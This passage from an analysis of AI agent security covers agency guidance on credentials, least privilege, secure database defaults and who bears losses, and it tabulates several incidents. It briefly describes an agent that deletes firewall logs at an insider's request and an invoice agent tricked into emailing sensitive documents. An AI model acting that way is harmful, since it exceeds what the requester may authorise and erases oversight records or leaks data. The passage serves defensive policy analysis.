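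| May 2026 | ASD's ACSC and partners | Warn against static, shared or poorly protected keys | Least privilege, never broad access, and only low-risk tasks |
| August 2026 | NIST | Separate credentials for each agent, and short-lived tokens | Narrow permissions, without relying too heavily on human approval |
| September 2026 | NIST | How to issue, verify and revoke tokens | Not specific to agents |

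None of these documents by itself requires a platform to change anything. Nearly everyone recommends least privilege, but Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and the later advice doesn't answer that question.

The six cyber agencies avoid much of the difficulty by advising organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out a mail assistant that can search private files. But they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organizations have apparently accepted more risk.

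One of their examples shows how excess write access can turn an ordinary request into an attack. A company gives an agent write access to whole file systems so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete the logs. Checking the agent's permissions only at startup wouldn't prevent this, because the agent itself is allowed to delete the logs. The system has to check what the person making the request is allowed to do.

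An issuer can limit what an API key permits, as Supabase does with its new tokens. NIST's statement that API keys provide broad, unscoped access is therefore too general, though it is true of many keys.

NIST's project will initially focus on companies, where administrators can see and control the agents. It leaves agents run by individuals for possible later work, though people who run OpenClaw at home may need more help. NIST acknowledges that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path", or they will keep giving agents their own passwords.

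The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to turn the project into a practice guide with worked examples. In late October, it was still setting out principles in the post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

OWASP's list is useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents. Shen and colleagues consider the categories too broad for engineers who work on MCP. For example, a server that turns malicious after a review fits several categories, none of which identifies the specific fix.

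### Who pays and who could prevent the loss

Platforms usually hold their customers responsible for configuring access correctly. Supabase wrote in January that "application-level security remains the responsibility of each customer." Snap's *Hardening the Data API*, which covers databases that run on Supabase's software, lists row-level security (RLS) among the developer's responsibilities. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, likewise describes Moltbook's database as misconfigured and names Moltbook as the developer.

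This division is reasonable for rules that only the developer can write, since Supabase can't know whether a table holds public posts or private messages. But Supabase can keep every new table closed until someone decides who should have access, which adds little work to each project. When it explained the April change, Supabase mentioned tables that developers had forgotten to protect, which comes close to admitting that the old default was part of the problem.

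The people who lose money or data are often not the ones who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. Several people could have acted in each of these cases, so the last two columns are judgement calls:

| Case | Who bore much of the loss | A cheap way to prevent or limit it | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Owners whose keys and addresses leaked | Keep new tables closed by default | Database host |
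| METR | The developer that donated the model credits | Offer a spending limit | Key issuer |
| PocketOS | The company and its customers | Delay deletions through the API | Hosting provider |
| Claude Code's saved approvals | Developers whose passwords became public | Remove secrets before saving commands | Tool author |
| LiteLLM in October | People who installed the package | Cancel the exposed key in May | Tool author |

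The METR case is an exception because the model developer both lost the credits and could have offered a limit. In the other cases, the company that could have acted had less incentive to do so because its users bore much of the harm.

### Should secure defaults be mandatory?

The people whose agents used Moltbook had no say in how its database worked and no practical way to check it. This is the best argument for making secure defaults compulsory. Competition may not make defaults secure, since loose ones are more convenient for beginners.

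But a new default can break working software, so Supabase allowed six months between its announcement and the final step, and planned six rounds of notices. Tutorials and scripts that rely on the old permissions will still fail on new tables. Supabase also publishes commands that let developers restore the old behaviour. These give visitors read and write permission on every existing table in the project's main area, including any the developer wanted to keep private, though RLS still protects tables that have it enabled.

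Mandatory rules would be harder on small open-source projects. A volunteer who publishes a free MCP server may have no budget for audits and no idea who uses it. If the law made volunteers responsible for how other people configure their servers, some would stop publishing and others would only add a disclaimer. MCP's own authorization rules have changed with every version, so detailed legal rules could also become outdated quickly.

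A narrower requirement for companies that host data, issue keys or run marketplaces would avoid most of this burden. These companies have paid staff, and one change can protect thousands of customers. The requirement could cover a few basics, such as closed tables, spending limits and prompt cancellation of leaked keys with dangerous permissions.

It would not cover software that people run themselves, including many of the exposed OpenClaw gateways. Safer defaults for that software still depend on its maintainers. An open-source project can adopt them without a legal requirement, as OpenClaw did with its 2.0 installer, which will not put an agent online without authentication.
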